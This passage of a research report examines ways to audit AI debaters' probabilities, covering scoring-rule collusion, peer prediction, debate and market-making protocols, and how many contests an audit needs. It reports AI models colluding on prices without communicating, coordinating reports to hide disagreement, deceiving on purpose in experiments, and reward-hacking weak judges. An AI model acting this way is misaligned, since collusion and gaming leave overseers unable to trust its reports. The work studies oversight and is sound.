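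The coherence penalty can also lead an honest party to misreport in order to fit its opponent's exaggeration. Suppose only A gains from raising its own report, at 0.02 per unit, while λ is 1 and f is 0.1. In equilibrium, A overstates its chance by 5.2 points. B wants only to minimise its own penalties, so it understates its chance by 4.8 points, which leaves a sum gap of just 0.5 points. Without the coherence penalty, A would overstate its chance by 10 points and B would tell the truth, so an auditor would see the whole 10-point gap.

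Honest reporting is also no longer the equilibrium if the parties disagree. Suppose each debater believes it has a 75% chance of winning, can predict the other's report, and doesn't change its belief in response. With the same weights, both report about 51%. The penalty has reduced the sum of their reports from 150% to about 102% without changing what either debater believes.

### Why experts who disagree can profit by reporting alike

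Dropping the coherence penalty and using only outcomes doesn't solve this problem if the parties can cooperate. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that any strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event rewards experts for hiding their disagreements. Whenever members of a group disagree, there is a common report that earns them a larger total whatever happens. Chun and Shachter call this opportunity *arbitrage*. (The forecasters profit at the expense of whoever pays them, whereas the arbitrage profit used to measure incoherence goes to a bettor at the forecasters' expense.)

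Suppose two debaters each believe they have a 75% chance of winning, but both say 50%. Their combined accuracy improves whoever wins, so a scheme that rewards accuracy also rewards them for hiding their disagreement.

Under the Brier score, experts who coordinate can guarantee a profit by all reporting the average of their beliefs. The profit grows with the square of their disagreement, so two experts who put an event at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two who put it at 40% and 60%.

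To coordinate, the parties must also be able to share their rewards. A debater who believes it has a 75% chance of winning expects a squared error of 0.1875 if it says 75% and 0.25 if it says 50%. It would agree to say 50% only if its opponent compensated it. AI systems with separate rewards may have no way to transfer them, but a developer who trains both systems on their combined reward gives them the same incentive to coordinate.

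*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report 60% instead, their total reward rises from 2.38 to 2.52 if it rains and from 1.78 to 1.92 if it doesn't. Any common report from 54.6% to 63.7% would also guarantee a higher total, so an observer can't infer the experts' beliefs from their reports.

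Chun and Shachter warn that a group that coordinates its reports is "falsely appearing to reach consensus". If experts scored with the Brier score all report the average of their forecasts, someone who needs only that average still gets it, but an auditor can't tell from the reports whether two opponents disagree.

Paying experts for doing better than the group average doesn't prevent arbitrage either. The payments always add up to zero, so the whole group can't profit, but a smaller coalition can profit at the expense of everyone else. Its members may not even know they belong to it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, pays them as if it had submitted those forecasts, and submits one common forecast instead. If the people disagree, the portal makes a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event.

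### Contracts that prevent arbitrage

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment scheme could rule out arbitrage. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) found one that works if every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. However, its payments may reach about 10¹³ for five experts who report between 10% and 90%. Scaling the payments down leaves experts with almost no incentive to report truthfully when their average report is near 50%.

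Freeman and colleagues also found schemes that work for all reports but give weaker incentives. One pays $1 to each expert whose forecast favoured what happened. Another pays everyone the score of the median report. Under this second scheme, honesty is never worse than lying and is sometimes better, but good and bad forecasters earn the same. Combining the two keeps some advantages of both.

Neyman and Roughgarden then found strictly proper contracts that rule out arbitrage for all reports. With two experts, the contract can simply pay each expert its own score minus the other's. An expert can't affect the other's score, so reporting honestly is still its best individual choice. The two payments always add to zero, so no joint report can increase the total.

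Subtracting the others' average score could still let some members of a group of m experts form a coalition, so Neyman and Roughgarden instead subtract (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average *report* and add a small adjustment. A coalition's total payment then depends only on the average of its members' reports, and any change to that average lowers the total in at least one outcome.

A contract that rules out arbitrage can still reward collusion. Arbitrage means a gain in every possible outcome, but a coalition may ignore outcomes its members consider unlikely. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of experts who are all certain that an event will happen. If there are three of them and the adjustment is very small, each expects a payment of about zero for saying so. If all three instead say the event is certain not to happen, each expects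 a payment of 6, because the contract deducts four times the score of the others' average report, and that score is now very poor.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes pairing experts at random and paying each the difference between its score and its partner's. The proof is about what each expert expects to earn individually, so it doesn't cover coalitions that share their winnings. Suppose two of four experts disagree and both report the average of their probabilities. If they are paired with each other, their total payment is still zero. If they are paired with the other two experts, their total is higher than if they had reported their own probabilities, whatever the outcome.

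If there are only two opponents and the auditor pays each the difference between their scores, the payments add up to zero even when both believe that A has a 30% chance and they report 80% and 20%. The pair loses nothing by misreporting, so any outside gain makes a large shift worthwhile. Scoring the two separately limits the shift to g/(4f), but it lets the pair profit by hiding a disagreement.

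Edwards points out that such a joint misreport isn't an equilibrium, because each expert could earn more by returning to the truth while the other kept lying. A coherence penalty weakens this incentive, because a party that returns to the truth alone opens a gap between the two reports. If λ is 1 and f is 0.1, the penalty cuts the most a party can gain by abandoning the joint misreport to one eleventh.

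### Scoring reports against other reports

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports, so it works without known outcomes. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) lists long-term forecasting among the uses of peer prediction. The sum-gap penalty is a crude version of the same idea, because it scores each party's report against its opponent's.

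Suppose two reviewers judge whether essays are good. Half of the essays are good, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. A reviewer who thinks an essay is good should expect the other to agree 68% of the time. If agreement earns a reward, each reviewer does best by being honest when the other is honest. But if both always say "good", they agree every time and earn more. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the reports contain no information about the essays.

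Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the standard version of peer prediction in 2005. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that this method makes honesty a strict equilibrium if the participants share a common prior and their private observations are statistically related. If the observations are unrelated, a participant can do at least as well by always giving the same report. Even when honesty is an equilibrium, it typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest payoff, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016).

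Later methods use several tasks to make uninformative reports unprofitable. A 2013 mechanism by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh rewards two reviewers for agreeing on the same essay and subtracts how often their reports on different essays agree. Reviewers who always say "good" agree just as often on different essays as on the same one, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Under its mechanism, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honest reporting, which earns strictly more than reporting without looking at the task.

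Another method makes a table of how often each combination of answers occurs and computes the table's *determinant*. For yes-or-no questions, this is the product of the two counts where the reviewers agree minus the product of the two counts where they disagree. The reward is the product of the determinants from two separate batches of tasks. According to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), this method needs twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four are enough for yes-or-no questions.

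The next table applies these rewards to the two reviewers, with typical counts for a batch of 100 essays.

| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement after subtracting different essays | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 18 points | 900 |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 0 points | 0 |
| Say "good" if the title has an even number of letters | 100% | 50 points | 2,500 |

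The multi-task methods defeat constant answers, but reviewers who both base their reports on the number of letters in the title earn more than honest ones. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that each report depends only on the reviewer's own judgment of the task. Two debaters who read the same transcript can see many features that have nothing to do with who will win, and they could use these in the same way. Debaters also state probabilities, whereas *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) notes that the guarantees typically rely on a limited set of separate signals and reports.

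Checking some reports against known answers is a more direct remedy. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares a scheme that pays people only for checked reports with one that adds peer prediction. For the main peer-prediction mechanisms known at the time, and under conditions the paper describes as natural, adding peer prediction never reduced the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive choice.

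### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the determinant reward to language models in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers a question, several others judge whether the answer is correct, and each judge's reward depends on how its judgments relate to those of the other judges. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that rewards one judge for agreeing with the model that answers, so a judge that recognises a wrong answer can get a higher reward by calling it correct.

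Chen and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the method keeps each model close to its starting behaviour, which they assume is roughly truthful, so the results don't show whether the reward would prevent collusion among models freer to change.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a different reward. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer to the same question. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then used this reward, with an expert of only 135 million parameters, to recover most of the accuracy the model had lost.

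Their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone. To test groups, they told one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer deceptively. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, a copy still gained on average by being honest, even when three of the four were deceptive.

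With two participants, one deceiver is half of the group. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

### Do opposed goals prevent coordination?

If every gain for A is an equal loss for B, the two have no joint gain to share by coordinating. In the earlier formula, g and the shift are then both zero. But opponents' interests are rarely completely opposed. A may gain 0.05 from a shift while B loses only 0.03, which leaves 0.02 to divide if A can compensate B. A coherence penalty also gives them a common interest, since both lose points when their reports don't match.

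Competing sellers are in a similar position. Each wants the other's customers, but both earn more if prices stay high. Keeping prices high without any agreement is called *tacit collusion*. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple trial-and-error algorithms can learn to price above the competitive level when they compete repeatedly.

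*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that, in theory, tacit collusion requires patience. Suppose two identical sellers equally share a profit of 1 in each period. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival takes almost the whole profit once, but the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. If a seller values next period's profit at δ times this period's, sharing forever is worth ½ / (1 − δ). That is at least 1 when δ is at least ½, so sellers with a lower δ would undercut each other.

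The same paper asks whether collusion survives when firms use different models, prompts and information, as real firms do. Lee (2026) tested the effect of different models in *Who Leads and Who Collects* by having language models from four providers set prices in simulated markets with four sellers. The models couldn't communicate. Lee ran each market for 200 periods and tested every combination in which all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different model.

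When all four sellers used the same model, Claude and Gemini markets earned 72% to 79% of the monopoly rent, the extra profit available if the sellers acted as one company. DeepSeek markets earned 24%. GPT markets earned none because their prices drifted above the level that a monopolist would choose.

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Gemini started with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down, so markets that included it were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, so stronger models may behave differently.

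These experiments show that language models with competing goals can coordinate without communicating, and that choosing opponents from different developers may not prevent it. They didn't involve probabilities, and the sellers had 200 periods to respond to each other. Debaters under a coherence penalty may need less time, because a debater that matches its opponent's report avoids the penalty at once. A seller that keeps its price high gives up an immediate profit, which is only worthwhile if a future reward makes up for it.

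## Can an opponent be rewarded for exposing bad probabilities?

An auditor can reward one opponent for showing that the other's probability is wrong, instead of penalising both for a sum gap. This requires a way to determine which of them is right.

### Debate and its weak point

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge decides who wins. A debater can attack one step of its opponent's argument, then one step of the opponent's defence, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system writing a large change to a program and another looking for bugs. After several exchanges, the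 judge only has to decide which version of a software library the program uses.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

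Debaters with limited computing power face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which both sides know an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. Suppose a debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. A fast test shows the claim is false. The debater then divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to find it the opponent would have to factor the number, and no known method is fast enough.

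One form of debate already rewards an opponent for exposing a bad probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which a prover defends the result of a long computation that involves chance. At each step, the prover states a probability for the next result, and its opponent either accepts that probability or stops the debate to challenge it. The judge checks only the challenged probability, and whoever is right about it wins. A false probability stands if the opponent never challenges it. The prover also has to work through the full argument, which recursive debate was meant to avoid.

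### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which nobody has to find the mistake. One system, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only states probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover receives a small payment, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks its answer likely.
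3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
5. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the estimator pays the prover in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
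6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 3 with that subclaim as the claim.
7. At the last level, a human judges the chosen subclaim. The payment depends on the difference between that judgment and the estimator's probability, and again on whether the prover predicted its direction.

Most of these payments test whether the estimator's probabilities are coherent with each other, by comparing its earlier probability for a claim with the one its later answers imply. Only the last payment compares a probability with a judgment from outside the debate.

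### An example with two subclaims

Suppose the prover claims that a medical trial's conclusion is sound, which requires accurate data and a correct analysis. The claim splits once into these two subclaims, and the three payments have weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If the estimator gives the whole claim a probability p, the prover's first payment averages p/4. If the prover calls p too low and the estimator's later answers imply P, the second payment averages (P − p)/2. If the prover calls a subclaim's probability s too low, it gains 1 − s if the judge finds the subclaim true and loses s otherwise. Calling a probability too high reverses the sign of the payment.

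| Situation | Estimator's probability for the whole claim | Its probabilities for the two subclaims | Prover's average payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, estimator honest | 100% | 100%, 100% | 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Claim true, estimator too low throughout | 50% | 75%, 75% | 0.125 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.375 |
| Claim true, estimator too low at first, then honest | 50% | 100%, 100% | 0.125 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.375 |
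| One subclaim false, neither side knows which | 0% | 50%, 50% | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| One subclaim false, only the prover knows which | 0% | 50%, 50% | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

In the second row, the estimator gives a 50% chance that both subclaims are true, a 25% chance that only the first is, and a 25% chance that only the second is. Its answers fit together, but it loses 0.25 because the judge finds the chosen subclaim true. In the third row, the estimator avoids that loss by telling the truth about the subclaims, but loses the same amount for contradicting its first answer. Either way, the low estimate avoids a loss of 0.125 but leads to a loss of 0.25.

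The fourth row is a small obfuscated argument. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to name the false subclaim and would be wrong half the time. Here the estimator can give each subclaim 50%, and the prover gains nothing on average by guessing.

The last row shows why the estimator has to know roughly as much as the prover. The prover gave a wrong answer but earns twice as much as an honest prover, because it can direct the judge to a subclaim whose probability it knows is wrong.

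### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of successive splits, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payment to at most c/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

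In the medical example, ρ is 2 and d is 1. A prover that is always right can therefore earn 0.25, while one that is right 60% of the time can be limited to about 0.15. If training leads the estimator to play its best response to each version of the prover, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

The estimator in the second result may consult the prover's model, and it needs more computation than the prover. Its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments with only a few subclaims at each level.

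The argument is *stable* if an error of ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the whole claim by at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Suppose all ten are true, but the estimator claims that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance. Each probability is ten points too low, but the whole claim gets 0%. An honest estimator would give the same numbers for the ten intervals in the prime-number example. A judge would need many checks to tell the two cases apart, because nine of the ten intervals contain no factor.

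Arguments that combine a lot of evidence can be more stable. If a claim depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to remove the majority. Here ρ is 4. With three splits, an honest prover is guaranteed an average of 1/256, compared with 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. If an argument is less stable than the protocol allows, a correct prover may lose, but the limit on what a dishonest prover can earn still holds. (In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability with conditional probabilities.)

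The sum gap can't reveal an error that both parties share, but prover-estimator debate gives each of them a reason to correct one. An estimator that gives a false claim a high probability loses more reward to the prover than it had to, and the prover can gain reward by directing the judge to a false subclaim. This depends on the judge being right at the last level and on the prover making challenges. If the prover calls every probability "about right", the estimator loses reward only through the probabilities it gives, so it does best by giving 0% to whatever the prover answers.

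### Checking at random instead

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument without asking for probabilities. The prover labels each subclaim true or false. A challenger first checks that the argument isn't too sensitive, then picks a subclaim at random, with chances that depend on the argument's structure. After the last split, a human judges the chosen subclaim.

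In the medical example, the challenger picks each subclaim half the time, so if only one is false, it has a 50% chance of catching it. In the example with the studies, the chance is at least 25%. After d splits, the chance is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, three splits and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, whereas judging every final subclaim would take 970,299 judgments.

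Honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does, and this holds for each question, not just on average. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, but it must follow the random procedure. If its choices were predictable, a prover could put the false subclaim where the challenger wouldn't look. Li and colleagues also prove that if human judgments can be learned only by asking for them, no method can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d judgments. For this class of arguments, then, an overseer can find wrong answers without anyone stating a probability.

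### Experiments on debate

Nobody appears to have tested prover-estimator debate or its successor on language models, but researchers have tested simpler debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The training did not use known correct answers to the problems.

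Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer criticisms. Limiting them to 150 words stopped this, but also removed some useful detail.

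A critic also needs to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models and tasks. In three of them, a critic improved the judge's score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points. It did not help in the other two. The critic helped only when it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could.

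In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that chance might explain.

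Higher accuracy doesn't prove that honest debaters earn more than dishonest ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring that advantage directly and demonstrates the measure on debate.

### Predicting what a judge will come to believe

Market making turns the judge's final belief into something to predict. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together on yes-or-no questions:

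1. A *predictor* states the probability that a human judge will answer "yes" at the end.
2. A *trader* writes an argument to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability.
4. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing, and the judge then gives a final belief based on all the arguments.

The predictor does better the closer it comes to the judge's final belief, and the trader earns more the further it moves the prediction. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

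Suppose the predictor starts at 40%, an argument moves it to 70%, and the judge also ends at 70%. The predictor would have scored better by starting at 70%, and the trader would then have had nothing to gain from that argument. With enough training, the predictor should learn to start at the probability the judge would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

The only ground truth market making needs is the judge's belief. It can therefore expose an error that two opponents share, as long as some argument would change the judge's mind. But if the judge finds a false argument more convincing than the true ones, the predictor earns its best score by predicting the false belief. If the trader makes no effort, the prediction settles near the judge's uninformed opinion and looks just as stable. A trader that plans ahead could release information in small pieces to collect more reward, so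 Hubinger wants both models to consider only the current step.

Market making may demand more of the judge than debate does. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of 1,000 numbers. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to half the list, then half of that, and after about ten steps reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to work out the total from the arguments, which takes about 1,000 steps. A trader could shorten this by citing the predictor's totals for each half of the list, but the judge would then have to trust totals nobody had checked.

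A trader can also mislead with true information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event starts with a 10% chance, one fact raises it to 40%, and a second brings it down to 20%. An informant who earns more for larger changes would reveal only the first fact. The paper proposes paying each informant for how much its information improved the decision, as judged at the end, so that someone else can profit by revealing the second fact. But if rebutting a true claim takes little effort and defending it takes a lot, nobody will make the claim. A fixed group of informants could also collude, because their rewards don't add up to zero.

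*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version on 16 models and five question sets on facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model answered with a probability, and another copy tried to change it, for up to ten rounds. The final answers were more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in 22. Average gains were 6 to 10 points for Qwen models, while the average change for GPT models ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 2.7.

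This experiment didn't test the incentives, because neither copy was trained on the proposed rewards. The first copy also judged the answers itself instead of predicting a judge's belief. Some of the gain might have come from longer reasoning, since the baseline was the model's first answer.

### Letting the challenger choose the questions

A challenger can also look for incoherence. A forecaster can learn to pass a fixed list of checks without becoming more accurate, so Paleka and colleagues suggest training it against a second model that writes checks it predicts the forecaster will fail. They haven't tested this. If a forecaster answered 50% to everything, a challenger rewarded for finding violations would soon switch from checks on negations to checks on conditional probabilities, where that strategy fails. They also mention a less demanding option, which is to draw a random sample of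 checks for each question.

This method could find contradictions even when two opponents' stated chances of winning add up to 100%. Suppose A gives itself 60% and B gives itself 40%. The challenger then asks A for its chances if the judge accepts a key piece of evidence and if the judge rejects it, and A answers 65% and 70%. A's overall chance must lie between those two numbers, and 60% does not, so its answers are incoherent. But if A is wrong about the contest and its answers are all consistent with each other, no such question will expose the error.

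The challenger doesn't need to know how events turn out, but someone has to confirm that its questions are related in the way it claims. Otherwise, it could earn rewards with badly worded questions. In their tests, Paleka and colleagues used a language model to reject faulty negations and to avoid odd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A challenger rewarded for finding violations would have a reason to look for mistakes in that filter. If the challenger didn't try to find violations, an incoherent forecaster could pass as easily as a coherent one.

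The closest existing experiment is Dragonevskiy's, in which a trader learned to find profitable bets. The trader chose from bets it was given and did not write new questions.

### The ideal case

Ideally, a forecaster would face every possible challenger. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, defines such an ideal for a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements. Each day, the reasoner publishes its probabilities as prices and traders buy or sell at those prices, while a separate process gradually proves more statements. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

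Suppose the reasoner gives one very distant digit of π after another a 50% chance of being a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells a ticket on each digit for 50 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its digit is a 7, will gain an average of 40 cents per ticket. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that if prices never come to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader can use that method to exploit them.

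Proofs provide the ground truth here, so a trader could profit from an error even if every forecaster shared it. Prover-estimator debate applies a similar idea to a single opponent, because the estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

The guarantee applies in the long run, so traders can still make limited profits, and the definition sets no deadline for the reasoner to correct a mistake. The guarantee covers every efficient trader, so it doesn't depend on the effort of any particular one. The known algorithm achieves this by simulating more and more traders, which makes it far too slow for practical use. A real audit can use only the challengers that someone has built, and even if they all fail to profit, a better one might still profit.

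## How would an audit be run and its result read?

No standard procedure exists for checking whether opponents' probabilities fit together, and nobody appears to have run a full audit of this kind. The following design borrows precautions from existing experiments and tries to avoid their problems. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether two AI debaters, A and B, overrate their own sides:

1. Write pairs of complementary questions and verify that exactly one in each pair must come true.
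2. Record what each model believes before it has a side.
3. Assign the sides at random, hold the debate, then swap the sides and hold it again.
4. Question the debaters in separate sessions, with the same evidence.
5. Include questions whose answers will become known.
6. Calculate the average sum gap, with a margin of error that allows for repeated topics and models.

### Asking the questions

To check a pair of questions, the auditor lists every way the contest could end, including a tie, a withdrawal and a missing verdict. For each ending, exactly one of the two questions must have the answer "yes". The simplest way to ensure this is to require the judge to name one winner.

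Prasad and Nguyen asked for each private bet before the model could read its opponent's latest speech, because real debaters must also judge their position before they hear a reply. An auditor should instead ask once both debaters can read the whole transcript. If each then answers in a new session that contains only the transcript and its assigned side, neither can justify a high probability by private notes or by a speech it hadn't read.

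The two prompts should be identical except for the side, because even irrelevant remarks can change a model's coherence. They should also ask directly for a probability, whereas Prasad and Nguyen told models to think of their bets as dollar amounts.

Asking each question several times and averaging the answers removes some noise, but not the variation between contests. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), four answers per question halve the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, because that changes the behaviour under study.

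### Recording beliefs first

A debater may give its side a high chance because it has to defend that side, or because it already favoured it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured four models' views before any debate. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, asked each model every question five times, and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

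When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their earlier view if the judge's description suggested that the judge would disagree. An auditor should therefore assign sides at random. In debates where both models spoke at the same time, each model argued both positions on every question. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was fairly consistent in the position it chose on each question, with an average agreement of 84.5%. A debater's chance of winning could therefore depend heavily on its assigned position, so an 80% estimate of winning might be reasonable for one side and far too high for the other.

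Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief "relatively weak". An audit could improve on it by recording a probability instead of a position, which would distinguish a model that is 55% confident in an answer from one that is 95% confident. It could also keep the questions that produce inconsistent answers, since dropping them limits the results to topics on which the models have firm views.

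### What swapping sides reveals

In the table, A and B debate the same motion twice. The first number in each pair is the chance of winning stated by the side for the motion, and the second is the chance stated by the side against it.

| What the debaters think | A for, B against | Total | B for, A against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the motion 70% | 70%, 30% | 100% | 70%, 30% | 100% |
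| A gives the motion 70%, B gives it 30% | 70%, 70% | 140% | 30%, 30% | 60% |
| Both give it 50% but add 20 points for their own side | 70%, 70% | 140% | 70%, 70% | 140% |
| Both give it 70% but add 15 points for their own side | 85%, 45% | 130% | 85%, 45% | 130% |

The total in the first debate can be 140% either because the debaters disagree about the motion or because of role bias, where each favours whichever side it is assigned. After they swap sides, the total falls to 60% if they disagree about the motion, but stays at 140% if the cause is role bias.

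The auditor can also separate the two effects for each debater. If A gives itself a chance f when it argues for the motion and g when it argues against, then:

- A's role bias is (f + g − 1) / 2
- A's belief about the motion is (f + 1 − g) / 2

With 85% and 45%, the role bias is 15 points and the belief is 70%. These formulas assume that the bias is equally large in both roles. If A gives 85% and 30% instead, the formulas yield a bias of 7.5 points and a belief of 77.5%, but a recorded belief of 70% would suggest that the whole bias appears when A argues for the motion. Reading the debate might also have changed A's belief, so the auditor should have a copy of A with no assigned side read the transcript and give a probability.

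A debater that estimates it is more skilled than its opponent will raise its probability of winning in both roles, which looks like role bias. If the opponent makes the same estimate and lowers its own probabilities by the same amount, the totals still come to 100%. Auditors can avoid this problem by using copies of one model, or by asking whether a claim is true, since that doesn't depend on who argues for it.

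### How many contests are enough?

Suppose each debater's stated chance has a standard deviation of 10 points from contest to contest, and the two vary independently. The variance of their total is 10² + 10² = 200, so its standard deviation is about 14 points. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models, and the same arithmetic works for an average sum gap:

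n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / excess²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting an excess of that size if it exists (80% power). Detecting an average excess of 5 points takes 7.85 × 200 / 25, or about 63 contests, and detecting an excess of 2 points takes about 393. The exact requirements are slightly higher, about 65 and 395, because the auditor also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

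The assumed 10 points may be wrong. When copies of the same model debated each other in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, the standard deviation after the opening speeches was about 15 points overall. It ranged from 5 for DeepSeek's chat model to 27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although each model gave only 12 answers.

| Standard deviation of each report | Contests to detect a 5-point excess | Contests to detect a 2-point excess |
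|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 99 |
| 10 points | 63 | 393 |
| 15 points | 142 | 883 |
| 27 points | 458 | 2,861 |

The two reports may also be correlated. If both debaters recognise which side the judge will favour, one number rises as the other falls, so the total varies less. If each report has a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is −0.5, about 32 contests are enough to detect a 5-point excess. With a correlation of +0.5, which could arise if some topics make both sides more confident, the audit needs about 95.

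Private information can make the total vary much more. For honest opponents with a common prior, the sum gap can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, and at that maximum, detecting a 5-point excess would take about 785 contests. Giving both debaters the same evidence therefore also reduces the number of contests the audit needs.

### Repeated topics and models

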